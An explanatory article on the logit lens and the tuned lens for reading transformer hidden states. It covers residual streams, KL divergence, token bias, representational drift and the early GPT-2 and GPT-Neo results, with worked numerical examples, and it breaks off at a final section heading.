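# The logit lens's bias toward late layers and the tuned-lens correction

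## The residual stream, the final readout and what a lens does

The logit lens is a technique for looking inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models. A transformer passes vectors (lists of numbers) through a stack of layers, and a final readout step turns the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies that step to vectors from earlier layers, so that every layer yields a provisional prediction. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, and interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, now use it routinely.

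Early layers often look like noise through the logit lens. Part of the noise can come from the lens itself, which decodes every layer by rules that training fitted to the last one. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) proposed a correction, the tuned lens, which gives each layer its own learned map into the last layer's format. The distortion matters because researchers often base claims about stages of processing on depth profiles, which plot some reading against layer number. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026), for instance, tracks the scores of the answer letters A, B, C and D across layers to study where models commit to an answer. If the lens understates what early layers hold, such a stage may appear later than it occurs.

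### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which nostalgebraist first tried the lens, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given some text, a language model assigns each token a probability of coming next. In an illustrative example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the prompt is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

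The model first looks up a vector for each token of the prompt, called its embedding, and combines it with information about the token's position. In the largest GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 coordinates and passes through 48 layers. Each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward step, which works on each position separately. Each step computes an update and adds it to the vector.

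The running vector at a given position is the residual stream, and its value after a particular number of layers is a hidden state. With $h_\ell$ for the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ for everything the layer computes, the rule is

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

Through attention, $F_\ell$ also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions, which the notation omits. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it.

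The rule holds in this simple form only for pre-norm transformers. Transformers periodically rescale their vectors to keep the numbers in a workable range. A pre-norm model rescales only the copy of the vector that goes into each step and leaves the stream itself alone. The original 2017 transformer was post-norm, meaning it rescaled the stream after every addition, so its final vector was not a plain sum. Pre-norm models, which suit the logit lens better, now dominate. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a post-norm network that plays chess, had to extend the method to account for the extra normalizations.

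### The final readout

After the last layer, three operations turn the hidden state into a prediction.

The readout starts with the final normalization, which brings the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a gain, a number set during training. The traditional version is LayerNorm, but most recent models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, as *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) notes.

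The model then multiplies the normalized vector by the unembedding $W_U$, a fixed matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, called its logit. A token's logit is high when the vector points in the direction of that token's column.

Last, the softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}.$$

With two tokens and logits of 4 and 2, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 104 and 102 would give the same result.

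Training adjusts all of this together. The loss at each position is $-\log p$ of the token that actually came next, and it is computed by applying the final normalization and the unembedding only to last-layer states. Training therefore doesn't require them to work on a state from layer 10. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their chapter on transformers, give this as the reason why the logit lens "doesn't always work perfectly". Many models use one matrix both to look up embeddings and, transposed, to produce logits. This also links the unembedding to the bottom of the stack, but it doesn't guarantee that the matrix can decode states from the middle layers.

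### What the lens leaves out

Applying the update rule over and over, from layer $\ell$ to the last layer $L$, expresses the final logits in terms of any intermediate state:

$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}\Big[\,h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L} F_k(h_k)\Big]\,W_U .$$

The sum collects everything that the remaining layers add. The logit lens sets that sum to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}[\,h_\ell\,]\,W_U .$$

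The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if "nothing more is added to the residual stream" (*What do your logits know?*, 2026). It needs no training or extra parameters, which explains much of its appeal.

The logit lens treats the later layers' contribution as zero, which can change the top prediction. If the scale of the normalization is held fixed, the logits are a sum of one contribution per layer, as in *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025). Suppose the vocabulary contains only "cat" and "dog". A mid-depth state contributes logits of 1 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and the remaining layers add 3 and 0. The model's final logits are 4 and 2, which give "cat" a probability of 88%. The lens uses only the mid-depth logits of 1 and 2, so it gives "dog" a probability of 73%.

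Whether the lens is misleading here depends on why the later layers add 3 to "cat". If they add it because of information in this particular prompt, the lens is right that the evidence at mid-depth favoured "dog". If they add 3 to "cat" on every prompt, a mid-depth score of 1 for "cat" against 2 for "dog" already amounts to a prediction of "cat", and the lens's ranking is wrong. Belrose and colleagues raise this second possibility when they call zero a "somewhat arbitrary" choice, since the updates of later layers may be far from zero on average and the network may have come to rely on that average. Their tuned lens can include such a constant.

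### Entropy, KL divergence and perplexity

Papers on lenses rely on three measures. A two-token vocabulary is enough to illustrate all of them, using a model whose final output $p$ gives the first token probability 0.9 and the second 0.1.

The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$ measures how spread out a single distribution is. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two tokens, while a split of 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.47 bits. Entropy does not depend on which token is most likely, so a readout can have low entropy and still assign the highest probability to the wrong token.

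KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \log_2 \frac{p_v}{q_v}.$$

Here $p$ is usually the model's final output and $q$ the output of the lens. If the lens gives an even split, the divergence is 0.53 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the result, in this example to 0.74 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. A reader pointed this out to nostalgebraist, who had pictured the predictions as moving along a path, and the post now includes a correction. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

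Perplexity scores a readout against the actual text. It is 2 raised to the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability the readout gave to the token that came next. If the first token comes next nine times out of ten, a readout that always gives an even split has a perplexity of 2, equivalent to guessing blindly between two options. The model's own output then has a perplexity of 1.38, and a readout with the probabilities reversed has 8.03, which is much worse than guessing.

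| Lens output | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence from final output (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.47 | 0 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.47 | 2.54 | 8.03 |

A lens can be scored by its KL divergence from the model's final output or by its perplexity on the actual text. A lens could in principle achieve lower perplexity than the final output if later layers make good predictions worse, but those differences would still increase its KL divergence.

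### Three meanings of "uninformative"

If the lens shows gibberish at layer 5, three different situations could explain it, so the gibberish alone doesn't show that the layer holds nothing of interest.

The information may be absent. The clearest case is a model with no layers, which Elhage and colleagues use as a starting point. It embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it, so it can capture only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Anything that depends on earlier words is missing from a token's position until attention brings it in.

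Together, though, the hidden states at all positions lose very little information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard conditions on architecture and training, different prompts lead to different last-token states with probability one, so the full set of hidden states at any layer determines the prompt. The team found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons on six models, and their algorithm recovered exact prompts from hidden states. The states at an early layer also determine the model's final answer, since the remaining layers compute it from those states alone. To be useful, "absent" therefore has to mean something weaker, namely that the network has not yet done the computation that would let a simple readout find the answer. How simple the readout must be is a choice, and much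 of the argument over lenses depends on that choice.

The information may instead be present in another form. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist imagines a model in which each layer first rotates its input by some arbitrary amount. The model loses no information and computes what it did before, but the lens produces nonsense because the directions in a middle layer no longer line up with the columns of $W_U$. Real transformers do not rotate their states wholesale, but a milder version of this problem is the usual explanation for the lens's poor results at middle layers. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) summarizes the tuned-lens account as representations "living in a rotated basis".

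Finally, the information may be present but concern something other than the next token. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the stream represents the current token in the earlier layers and the following token only towards the top. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of positional information at layer 2, stored at right angles to the unembedding. Exact right angles are unlikely, since with 50,257 columns in 1,600 dimensions there would ordinarily be no direction at right angles to all of them. The idea is sound as an approximation, because Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other uses. The information can also be more abstract than position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes Anthropic's Claude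 Sonnet 4.5 counting to five while its middle layers carry "halfway" and "done", words found in neither the prompt nor the answer. Even a perfect translation of such a state into a next-token prediction could miss them.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which applies the lens to models that run the same layers repeatedly, treats a high lens score only as evidence that a state lines up with the output vocabulary. The study tests separately whether the model goes on to use what the state contains, by altering the states and observing what changes.

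### Three senses of "bias"

The word "bias" has three meanings in this literature, sometimes within a single paper.

In neural networks, a bias is a constant that a layer adds to its result. The tuned lens has one for each layer, and "learned offset" is the safer name for it because "offset" doesn't suggest error.

Belrose and colleagues call the logit lens a biased estimator of the model's output because, averaged over a large body of text, it gives some vocabulary items more probability than the final layer does and others less. They measure this token bias as the KL divergence between the two average distributions. A lens with no token bias can still be useless. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on half of all texts and 0.1 and 0.9 on the other half. A lens that always gives each token 0.5 matches the model's averages exactly, but its KL divergence from the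 model's output is 0.53 bits on every text.

Late-layer bias is the tendency of a readout built for the last layer to make later layers look more informative than earlier ones. Some of this bias follows from the formula alone. The lens leaves out the updates from layers after the one it reads. After the last layer there are no such updates, so the lens output matches the model's exactly, and every logit-lens profile ends at a KL divergence of zero, whatever the earlier layers contain. Token bias can add to the effect when the constant contributions missing from an early reading are large. A learned offset can supply those constants, but it cannot undo a rotation of the representation between layers.

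## The first logit-lens results on GPT-2 and the failure on GPT-Neo (2020–2021)

The first logit-lens plots, in nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT*, used the largest GPT-2 model, run on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Nostalgebraist took two consecutive ten-token stretches from the middle of the abstract, decoded the hidden states at every second one of the layers, numbered 0 to 47, and presented the results in three displays.

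One display shows the lens's top token at each layer and position. The early guesses are mostly wrong but often sensible. After "GPT-3, an", they include "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the lens gives "oreceptor" and then "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". After "model with 175", it gives "million", and the model's final prediction is a comma. The abstract continues with "billion".

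The top token alone doesn't show which other tokens ranked highly, so another display gives the rank, at each layer, of the token that the model finally ranks first. After "175", that token is the comma. This display measures agreement with the model's own output, whether or not that output is right. By the middle layers, the model's final top token was usually among the leading candidates. The last display plots the KL divergence between the final output and the reading at each layer, which compares the whole distributions.

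From these plots, nostalgebraist inferred that predictions develop in phases across the layers. Very early layers sometimes yield nonsense, the next ones yield shallow guesses of the right part of speech or register, and later ones yield better guesses, though some of these phases can be missing. In a highly repetitive passage, the repetition appeared in the lens's output only in the upper half of the network. Taken literally, this account means that the model makes little useful prediction in its first layers, but the plots can't rule out that the early layers hold a prediction in a form the lens can't decode. The post does warn that the states probably contain information that the logits do not reveal.

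### The input that seemed to vanish

nostalgebraist was most surprised by how abruptly the input disappeared from the readings. Before the first layer, the lens returns the current token. After that layer, the readings almost never resembled the token, and their KL divergence from the final output had dropped sharply. It would have been less puzzling if early layers had resembled the input and late layers the output, with a switch somewhere in between. The model seemed to discard the input immediately and work from then on "in predictive space", as the post speculatively puts it.

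Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested also measuring the divergence from the input, and nostalgebraist added the results to the post. The jump was still there when measured this way, but it was much smaller. The divergence from the input never reached 30, the top of the colour scale, while the divergence from the final output had gone far beyond it.

Much of this difference comes from how KL divergence is calculated. A bare embedding's reading puts nearly all its probability on one token, the input. Suppose the final output gives another token a probability of 0.9 and the embedding's reading gives it one in a billion. That token alone contributes $0.9 \times \log_2(0.9/10^{-9})$, or about 27 bits. After one layer the reading is more spread out, so the divergence falls sharply even if the new guesses are poor. The divergence from the embedding's reading to a layer's reading depends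 almost entirely on how much probability the layer leaves on the input token. If that probability is one in ten thousand, the divergence is about 13 bits.

Ranks showed a similar pattern. After the first layer, the input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. Three commas in the same passage followed very different paths, so the token's identity can't be the whole explanation.

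Another example required GPT-2 to copy a word from earlier in the text. The text contained a sentence about how people who say "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter, followed by a second sentence that began with the same phrasing and stopped just before "plasma" was due again. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens showed the word only in the very last layers, even though the repeated phrasing made the answer obvious. At the position of the first "plasma", the input token kept a strikingly high rank. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers might preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them. This guess did not easily explain why "G" and "PT" were poorly preserved at their first appearance in the GPT-3 abstract.

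The lens may be accurate in showing "plasma" only in late layers. Attention has to copy the word to the final position from earlier in the text, and it may not do so until a late layer. The lens output is also compatible with attention copying the word in an earlier layer and storing it in a form that the unembedding does not decode.

Another idea in the post was that an early state might encode the kind of word that usually follows "plasma" instead of "plasma" itself. One of nostalgebraist's objections was that every layer would have to memorize the mapping from tokens to likely successors. This looks weak, because the residual stream carries forward whatever the first layer writes. In the forum discussion *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, one commenter reported, with medium confidence, that GPT-2's first feedforward step acts almost as part of the embedding. Removing it ruined performance, while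 removing other feedforward steps did not. The other objection, that early readings are often oddities such as "Garland" rather than plausible successors, is stronger.

### A model the lens could not read

nostalgebraist explained why the logit lens works on GPT-2 by contrasting GPT-2 with an imagined model whose layers each rotate their input. A two-dimensional example shows why the lens fails on the imagined model. Let the unembedding column for "cat" be $(1, 0)$ and the column for "dog" be $(0, 1)$. A state of $(3, 1)$ gives "cat" a logit of 3 and "dog" a logit of 1. A quarter turn changes the state to $(-1, 3)$, so the lens now gives "cat" a logit of -1 and "dog" a logit of 3. A later layer can undo the turn and recover "cat", but the lens applies the unembedding columns directly to the rotated state.

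Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) later built such a network in *SliceGPT*, which compresses language models by rotating their internal vectors and then trimming the least important directions. They prove that applying one rotation throughout a model, with matching changes to its weight matrices, doesn't change its output. It doesn't change the logit lens's output either, because the unembedding rotates with the states. Using a different rotation for each block (an attention or feedforward step) also preserves the model's output, but it requires adding a matrix that ordinary transformers lack to the path that carries the old vector past the block.

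This supports the first of nostalgebraist's two reasons why real models stay readable, the residual connection. A layer adds to the stream and cannot replace it directly. To turn a state $h$ into a rotated state $hQ$, the layer would have to add $h(Q - I)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For a quarter turn, that update is about 1.41 times as long as $h$, so it is far easier for the layer to leave the state roughly where it was.

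The second reason is weight decay, a training penalty on the squares of a network's weights. One change of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten changes of size 0.1 add only 0.1 in total. The penalty therefore favours spreading a computation over many layers in small steps, which would explain why the readings change smoothly.

Small changes between layers can still add up. Turning a vector by two degrees takes an update only 3.5% as long as the vector, and 47 such turns in the same direction come to 94 degrees. Residual connections and weight decay are good reasons to expect neighbouring layers to share a format, but much weaker reasons to expect it of layers as far apart as 5 and 47. The logit lens needs distant layers to share a format.

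Experiments by Belrose and colleagues fit this distinction. They deleted the layers of the 32-layer model Pythia 6.9B one at a time. Deleting the first layer did serious harm, but deleting any other barely raised perplexity. Adjacent layers must therefore use similar formats, though removing a single layer does not test whether distant ones do. The team also compared each layer's update with the direction that would raise the loss. At every layer, the update pointed against that direction at least 95% of the time, so layers do tend to improve the prediction step by step. But the cosine similarity (1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles) never exceeded 0.05 in size, which means that at most about 0.25% of an update's squared length lay along that direction.

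Ashkboos and colleagues had hoped to use a single rotation for the whole network, but they had to compute a separate one for each block because the signals at different blocks "were not aligned". None of these experiments varies weight decay, so its contribution remains a conjecture.

### One matrix for input and output

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up embeddings and to score output tokens, which also affects the lens's early readings. If we ignore position and normalization, applying the lens to token $v$'s embedding $e_v$ gives each candidate token $w$ the score $e_v \cdot e_w$. If the vectors have similar lengths and point in different directions, $v$ itself gets the highest score. A commenter in *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* confirmed that decoding GPT-2's embeddings this way almost always returns the input token.

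The input token's embedding remains a term in every later state until a layer cancels it, so it biases the lens toward that token. If the layers' updates are small or unrelated to that token, the lens can keep returning "plasma" at the position of "plasma" even when the model doesn't predict that the word will repeat.

Models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices lack this built-in advantage. According to *Representational Capacity* (2026), a token's embedding and unembedding vectors in such models are largely at right angles. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, measured an average cosine similarity of 0.012 in one such model, the July 2024 version of OLMo-1B. The best linear map from one matrix to the other raised the average only to 0.574.

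Both designs are common. Lopardo and colleagues name most of the models below, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) adds Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2.

| Family | One shared matrix | Two separate matrices |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | GPT-Neo | Pythia |
| OLMo | OLMo-1B (February 2024) | OLMo-1B (July 2024), OLMo 2, OLMo 3 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B and larger |
| Llama | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3 |
| Others | GPT-2, Gemma, SmolLM2 | DeepSeek-V3 |

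Lopardo and colleagues found signs that sharing one matrix between input and output hurts the lens, even though the stream then begins in the vocabulary's own output format. They compared the two versions of OLMo-1B using tuned lenses. At the input, the KL divergence from the final output was about 9.2 bits in the version with a shared matrix and 7.0 bits in the other. They attribute this to the output role dominating training. In the first 1,000 steps, about 70% of the training signal reaching the shared matrix came from the output side, so the first layers must work with vectors that training shaped mainly for scoring predictions. That could also help to explain the abrupt change after GPT-2's first layer. The comparison rests on one training run of each kind, and the two runs used different versions of the training data.

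### GPT-Neo and the retained last layer

In May 2021 nostalgebraist released a code notebook that applied the lens to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3 that shares GPT-2's basic design. The lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 at various sizes but failed on GPT-Neo. A commenter in *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* describes the plots as showing extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last, with somewhat better results in the larger GPT-Neo models.

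GPT-Neo has residual connections and a shared matrix, so even together these are not enough to make a model readable. One commenter recalled that GPT-Neo had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and blamed the failure on that. Nobody in the thread tested whether dropout mattered for the lens.

A more concrete clue came from the embeddings of the 125-million-parameter version. Their average length is 11.4, and the average of all the vectors has a length of 11, so every embedding consists mostly of the same constant. If $m$ is that constant and $d_v$ is what distinguishes token $v$, then $e_v = m + d_v$, and $d_v$ has a length of only about 3. The score of candidate $w$ becomes

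$$e_v \cdot e_w = m \cdot m + m \cdot d_v + m \cdot d_w + d_v \cdot d_w .$$

The first two terms are the same for every candidate, so they don't affect the softmax. The last term favours the input token, which scores about $3^2 = 9$ for matching itself. But a candidate whose $d_w$ extends one unit further along $m$ gains 11 points on every input, which outweighs the match. Decoding GPT-Neo's embeddings therefore always returned the token with the longest vector. When the commenter subtracted the constant, the average cosine similarity between embeddings fell from 0.93 to 0.0024, and the matrix looked normal.

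If the constant persists into the middle layers, it would also distort the logit lens's readings there, in the same direction on every text. No one in the thread established whether it does, though Belrose and colleagues later measured a large token bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B.

The 2021 notebook also offered a repair, which was to keep the model's last layer as part of the decoder:

$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{ext}}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}\big[\,h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)\big]\,W_U .$$

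One variant of the logit lens passes the mid-depth state through the last layer before the usual readout, skipping the layers in between. If the last layer converts every state into the format that the unembedding needs, for instance by removing a constant, this variant includes that conversion. Nostalgebraist reported that it helped considerably with some models, but Belrose and colleagues judged it only partially successful. In their plot for GPT-Neo-2.7B, which uses this variant, nothing interpretable appears before layer 21.

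Decoding through the last layer also changes what a reading means. The last layer was trained on states from the layer just below it, and a state from layer 10 may lie far outside that range. The last layer also contains an attention step, which can bring in information from other positions that the model had not yet combined at layer 10. A sensible token could therefore reflect computation in the last layer. The state entering the last layer now gives the model's exact output, so the KL divergence reaches zero one layer earlier by construction and the late-layer bias remains.

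### Input tokens in BLOOM and OPT

Belrose and colleagues found a different failure in BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and in OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half the layers, the lens's top token was often the input token. In BLOOM 560M, the lens gave the input token a very high probability at many layers and positions. A plot of these results is easier to misread than gibberish because it shows real words with high probabilities, which a reader could take for predictions that the text will repeat itself.

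Using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding makes it easy for the lens to return the input token, but this can't be the whole cause, since GPT-2 also shares the matrix and its readings almost never look like the input. OPT-125M is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, yet the same lens shows its input token through most of its layers, so the 2020 finding that the input disappears from GPT-2's readings doesn't hold for transformers in general.

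GPT-2 suits the plain logit lens unusually well, which made it a fortunate choice for a first demonstration. In a small 2026 test, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the logit lens beat the newer Jacobian lens at recovering the model's top token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

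## How representations drift between the middle layers and the output

Belrose and colleagues attribute the logit lens's failures to two faults. The first is displacement: the lens omits the constant that later layers add on average. The second is that the directions carrying information change across layers. Both are kinds of representational drift, in which the residual stream encodes the same information differently at different layers, although they use the term mainly for changes of direction.

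### Displacement and rotation in two dimensions

Both faults appear even with a three-token vocabulary. In this example, the unembedding columns are A = (2, 0), B = (0, 2) and C = (−2, 0), and the final normalization is a plain RMSNorm, which divides a state by the root mean square of its coordinates. The last-layer state is (1, 0) when the model predicts A and (0, 1) when it predicts B.

The root mean square of (1, 0) is $\sqrt{(1+0)/2} \approx 0.71$, so the normalized state is (1.41, 0). The logits are 2.83 for A, 0 for B and −2.83 for C, which gives A a probability of 94%. The same steps give B a probability of 89% for the state (0, 1). RMSNorm changes only the length of the state here, so the direction alone determines which token has the highest probability.

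Now suppose that a middle layer already distinguishes the two cases, but the later layers add (0, 3) on every text. The mid-depth states are then the final ones shifted by (0, −3), which gives (1, −3) and (0, −2). The lens still ranks A first on the A state. On the B state, A and C tie and B comes last with 3%. Adding a constant $b_\ell$ before decoding,

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell),$$

restores both states exactly if $b_\ell$ is (0, 3). A rotation can't do this. Any rotation that makes B the top token on the B state also makes B or C the top token on the A state. A general matrix, which can stretch and reflect as well as turn, could get both top tokens right. But no matrix can undo the shift itself, because that means moving the zero vector, and a matrix always leaves the zero vector in place.

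The other fault would occur, for example, if the middle layer stored everything a quarter turn away from its final direction, so that the state for A was (0, 1) and the state for B was (−1, 0). The lens would then rank B first on the A state and C first on the B state. Both answers would be wrong, but the lens would give them probabilities as high as those it gives correct answers.

| State | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
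|---|---|---|---|
| A, final form (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| B, final form (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| A, displaced (1, −3) | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| B, displaced (0, −2) | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| A, rotated (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| B, rotated (−1, 0) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Adding a constant vector can't correct both readings after the rotation. Adding $(s, t)$ turns the A state into $(s, 1+t)$, where A beats B only if $s > 1 + t$. It turns the B state into $(s-1, t)$, where B beats A only if $s < 1 + t$, and the two conditions can't both hold. The matrix that sends $(x, y)$ to $(y, -x)$ reverses the rotation and corrects both readings. The tuned lens has a matrix and a constant for every layer, so it can make either kind of correction.

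In a real network, the later layers' updates have an average part and a part that varies with the text, and a constant can supply only the average. Belrose and colleagues also account for the average when they delete directions from a model's states to test whether those directions matter. They replace the state's component along each direction with its average value instead of zero, because a readout may use a coordinate that is always large and nearly constant as a hidden offset. Setting that coordinate to zero does great damage and makes it look informative, even if it carries no information about the text.

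### Token bias

Token bias compares the average predictions of the lens with those of the model. Let $p(v \mid x_{<t})$ be the probability that the final layer gives token $v$ at position $t$ of a text $x$, and $q_\ell(v \mid x_{<t})$ the probability that the lens gives it at layer $\ell$. The averages over all positions and texts are

$$p(v) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(v \mid x_{<t})\Big], \qquad q_\ell(v) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_\ell(v \mid x_{<t})\Big].$$

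The lens is unbiased at layer $\ell$ if its average prediction $q_\ell(v)$ equals the model's average output $p(v)$ for every token $v$. This never holds exactly, so we measure the token bias as the KL divergence $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)$.

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the token bias of the logit lens is around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The bias would be 4 bits if the lens gave the model's usual output tokens a sixteenth of their proper average probability and put the rest on tokens the model hardly ever predicts. For comparison, Belrose and colleagues found a difference of 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model about 75 times larger. The small model predicts much less well, but its average token frequencies are almost the same because they are easy for a language model to get right.

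The GPT-Neo figure comes from the variant of the lens that keeps the model's last layer as part of the decoder. The bias remains despite anything that layer does to bring states into the output format. The figure is also a lower bound on the lens's total error, measured as the average KL divergence from the final output at each position, because averaging distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them.

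Token bias is an unreliable measure of displacement because rotation can also produce it. A missing constant pushes every reading the same way, but in the toy example, if A and B states are equally common, the displaced states produce a token bias of 1.7 bits and the rotated states produce 1.9. Rotation can also leave no token bias. If we add a fourth token D = (0, −2), make all four equally common and rotate every state by a quarter turn, the lens predicts each token a quarter of the time, exactly as the model does, but is wrong on every text.

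### Betting against the lens

A logit-lens plot looks like a record of changing beliefs, in which the model first expects one token and then settles on another. Belrose and colleagues argue that a biased lens doesn't allow that reading. A rational agent's probability should already equal the average of the probabilities the agent expects to hold later. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 30% but knows that the evening forecast will, on average, say 50% should say 50% now. For a lens, the condition is

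$$q_\ell(v \mid x_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(v \mid x_{<t}) \;\big|\; q_\ell(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\big].$$

Among all positions where the lens gives the same reading, the final output should match that reading on average. If it does, the lens and the final output give each token $v$ the same average probability over all text, $q_\ell(v) = p(v)$, so a lens with token bias fails the condition.

An agent whose predictions are systematically biased loses money to anyone who bets against it knowing the direction of the bias. Suppose the lens gives some token an average probability of 1% and the final layer gives it 5%. At the lens's prices, a ticket that pays one dollar if the token comes next costs one cent on average. If the final layer's average is right about the text, the ticket pays out five cents on average. A bettor can buy any number of tickets, which is why Belrose and colleagues write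 of "unbounded profit in expectation".

Token bias can also be read as a betting return. Suppose the lens's average probabilities set the odds at every position, and a gambler who knows only the model's average token frequencies spreads a stake over the vocabulary in those proportions. Over many positions, a token bias of $D$ bits multiplies the stake by a typical factor of $2^D$ per bet. That factor is 16 to 32 for GPT-Neo-2.7B and about 1.005 for the two Pythia models.

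The Dutch book argument assumes that the final layer's average probabilities are roughly accurate. Belrose and colleagues measure bias against the model's output, but the bets pay out according to the next token in the text, so a gambler who relied on badly wrong averages could lose. The assumption is mild because training pushes these averages towards the true frequencies. The gambler can also avoid it by reselling each ticket at the final layer's price. The profit is an average over many bets, whereas philosophers usually use "Dutch book" to mean a guaranteed gain.

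A deeper objection to the betting argument is that no new evidence arrives between layers, since the whole prompt is present from the start and the layers only compute with it. The argument still holds, because an estimate made partway through a calculation can also be bad, and if it errs in the same direction every time, a fixed correction improves it with very little extra computation. Belrose and colleagues cite a work on logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner should assign probabilities to the results of unfinished computations.

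In the displacement example, the middle layer separates A from B perfectly, and the later layers add the constant on every text. The bad odds come from decoding the middle layer's state without that constant. The model never makes a prediction from this incomplete state, so its own processing is not exploitable, and the argument does not show a fault in the model.

Removing token bias also doesn't make a lens's readings a sequence of beliefs. The rotated four-token lens has no token bias, but a gambler can still beat it by betting on A whenever it shows B. A lens that always splits its probability evenly between two equally common tokens even satisfies the full condition, but its readings are what a rational agent would give before learning anything about the text. To count as beliefs, the readings would have to satisfy the condition at every layer and also carry information about the particular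 text.

### Covariances across the layers of Pythia 12B

For changes of direction, Belrose and colleagues turned to covariance matrices. The covariance matrix of a layer records how each pair of coordinates varies together over a body of text. It shows along which directions the hidden states differ most from one another. To compare layers $i$ and $j$ of Pythia 12B, they used

$$\frac{\langle \Sigma_i, \Sigma_j\rangle_F}{\|\Sigma_i\|_F\,\|\Sigma_j\|_F},$$

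where the numerator multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products. The result is 1 if the matrices are the same up to scale, so longer vectors in later layers don't affect it.

If a layer's representations have variance 9 along one coordinate and 1 along the other, rotating them by a quarter turn gives a covariance similarity of $(9 + 9)/(81 + 1) = 0.22$ with the original. Shifting them all by the same amount leaves the score at 1 because covariance ignores the average, so the measure detects changes in direction but not shifts.

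A few extreme coordinates can dominate the similarity score. Adding a third coordinate with a variance of 1,000 in both layers to the example raises the similarity from 0.22 to above 0.999, even though the other two coordinates have still traded places. If only one of two otherwise identical layers has the extreme coordinate, their similarity drops to about 0.12. Layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two such outlier dimensions, which dominate the covariance. They also cause problems for the readout because the final normalization shrinks every other coordinate when one is very large.

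After removing the two outlier dimensions, Belrose and colleagues found that covariances drifted smoothly across layers, becoming less similar the further apart the layers were. They also report that the covariance often changes sharply at the final layer. A sharp change there is the most harmful to the logit lens, because the lens takes a readout trained on states after the change and applies it to states before it.

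Layers change the covariance partly by adding information, so a changed covariance doesn't prove that old information has moved to new directions. Applying the translator trained for one layer to the states of another is a more direct check. The loss in accuracy was small for nearby layers and tended to be larger where the covariances differed more, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between loss and covariance similarity. We would expect this if the translators correct for drift. Part of the correlation may reflect distance, since both quantities change as layers get further apart. Covariance similarity also can't explain why moving a translator from a layer with the outlier dimensions to a layer without them did more harm than the reverse, since the similarity is the same in both directions.

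### Drift in newer models

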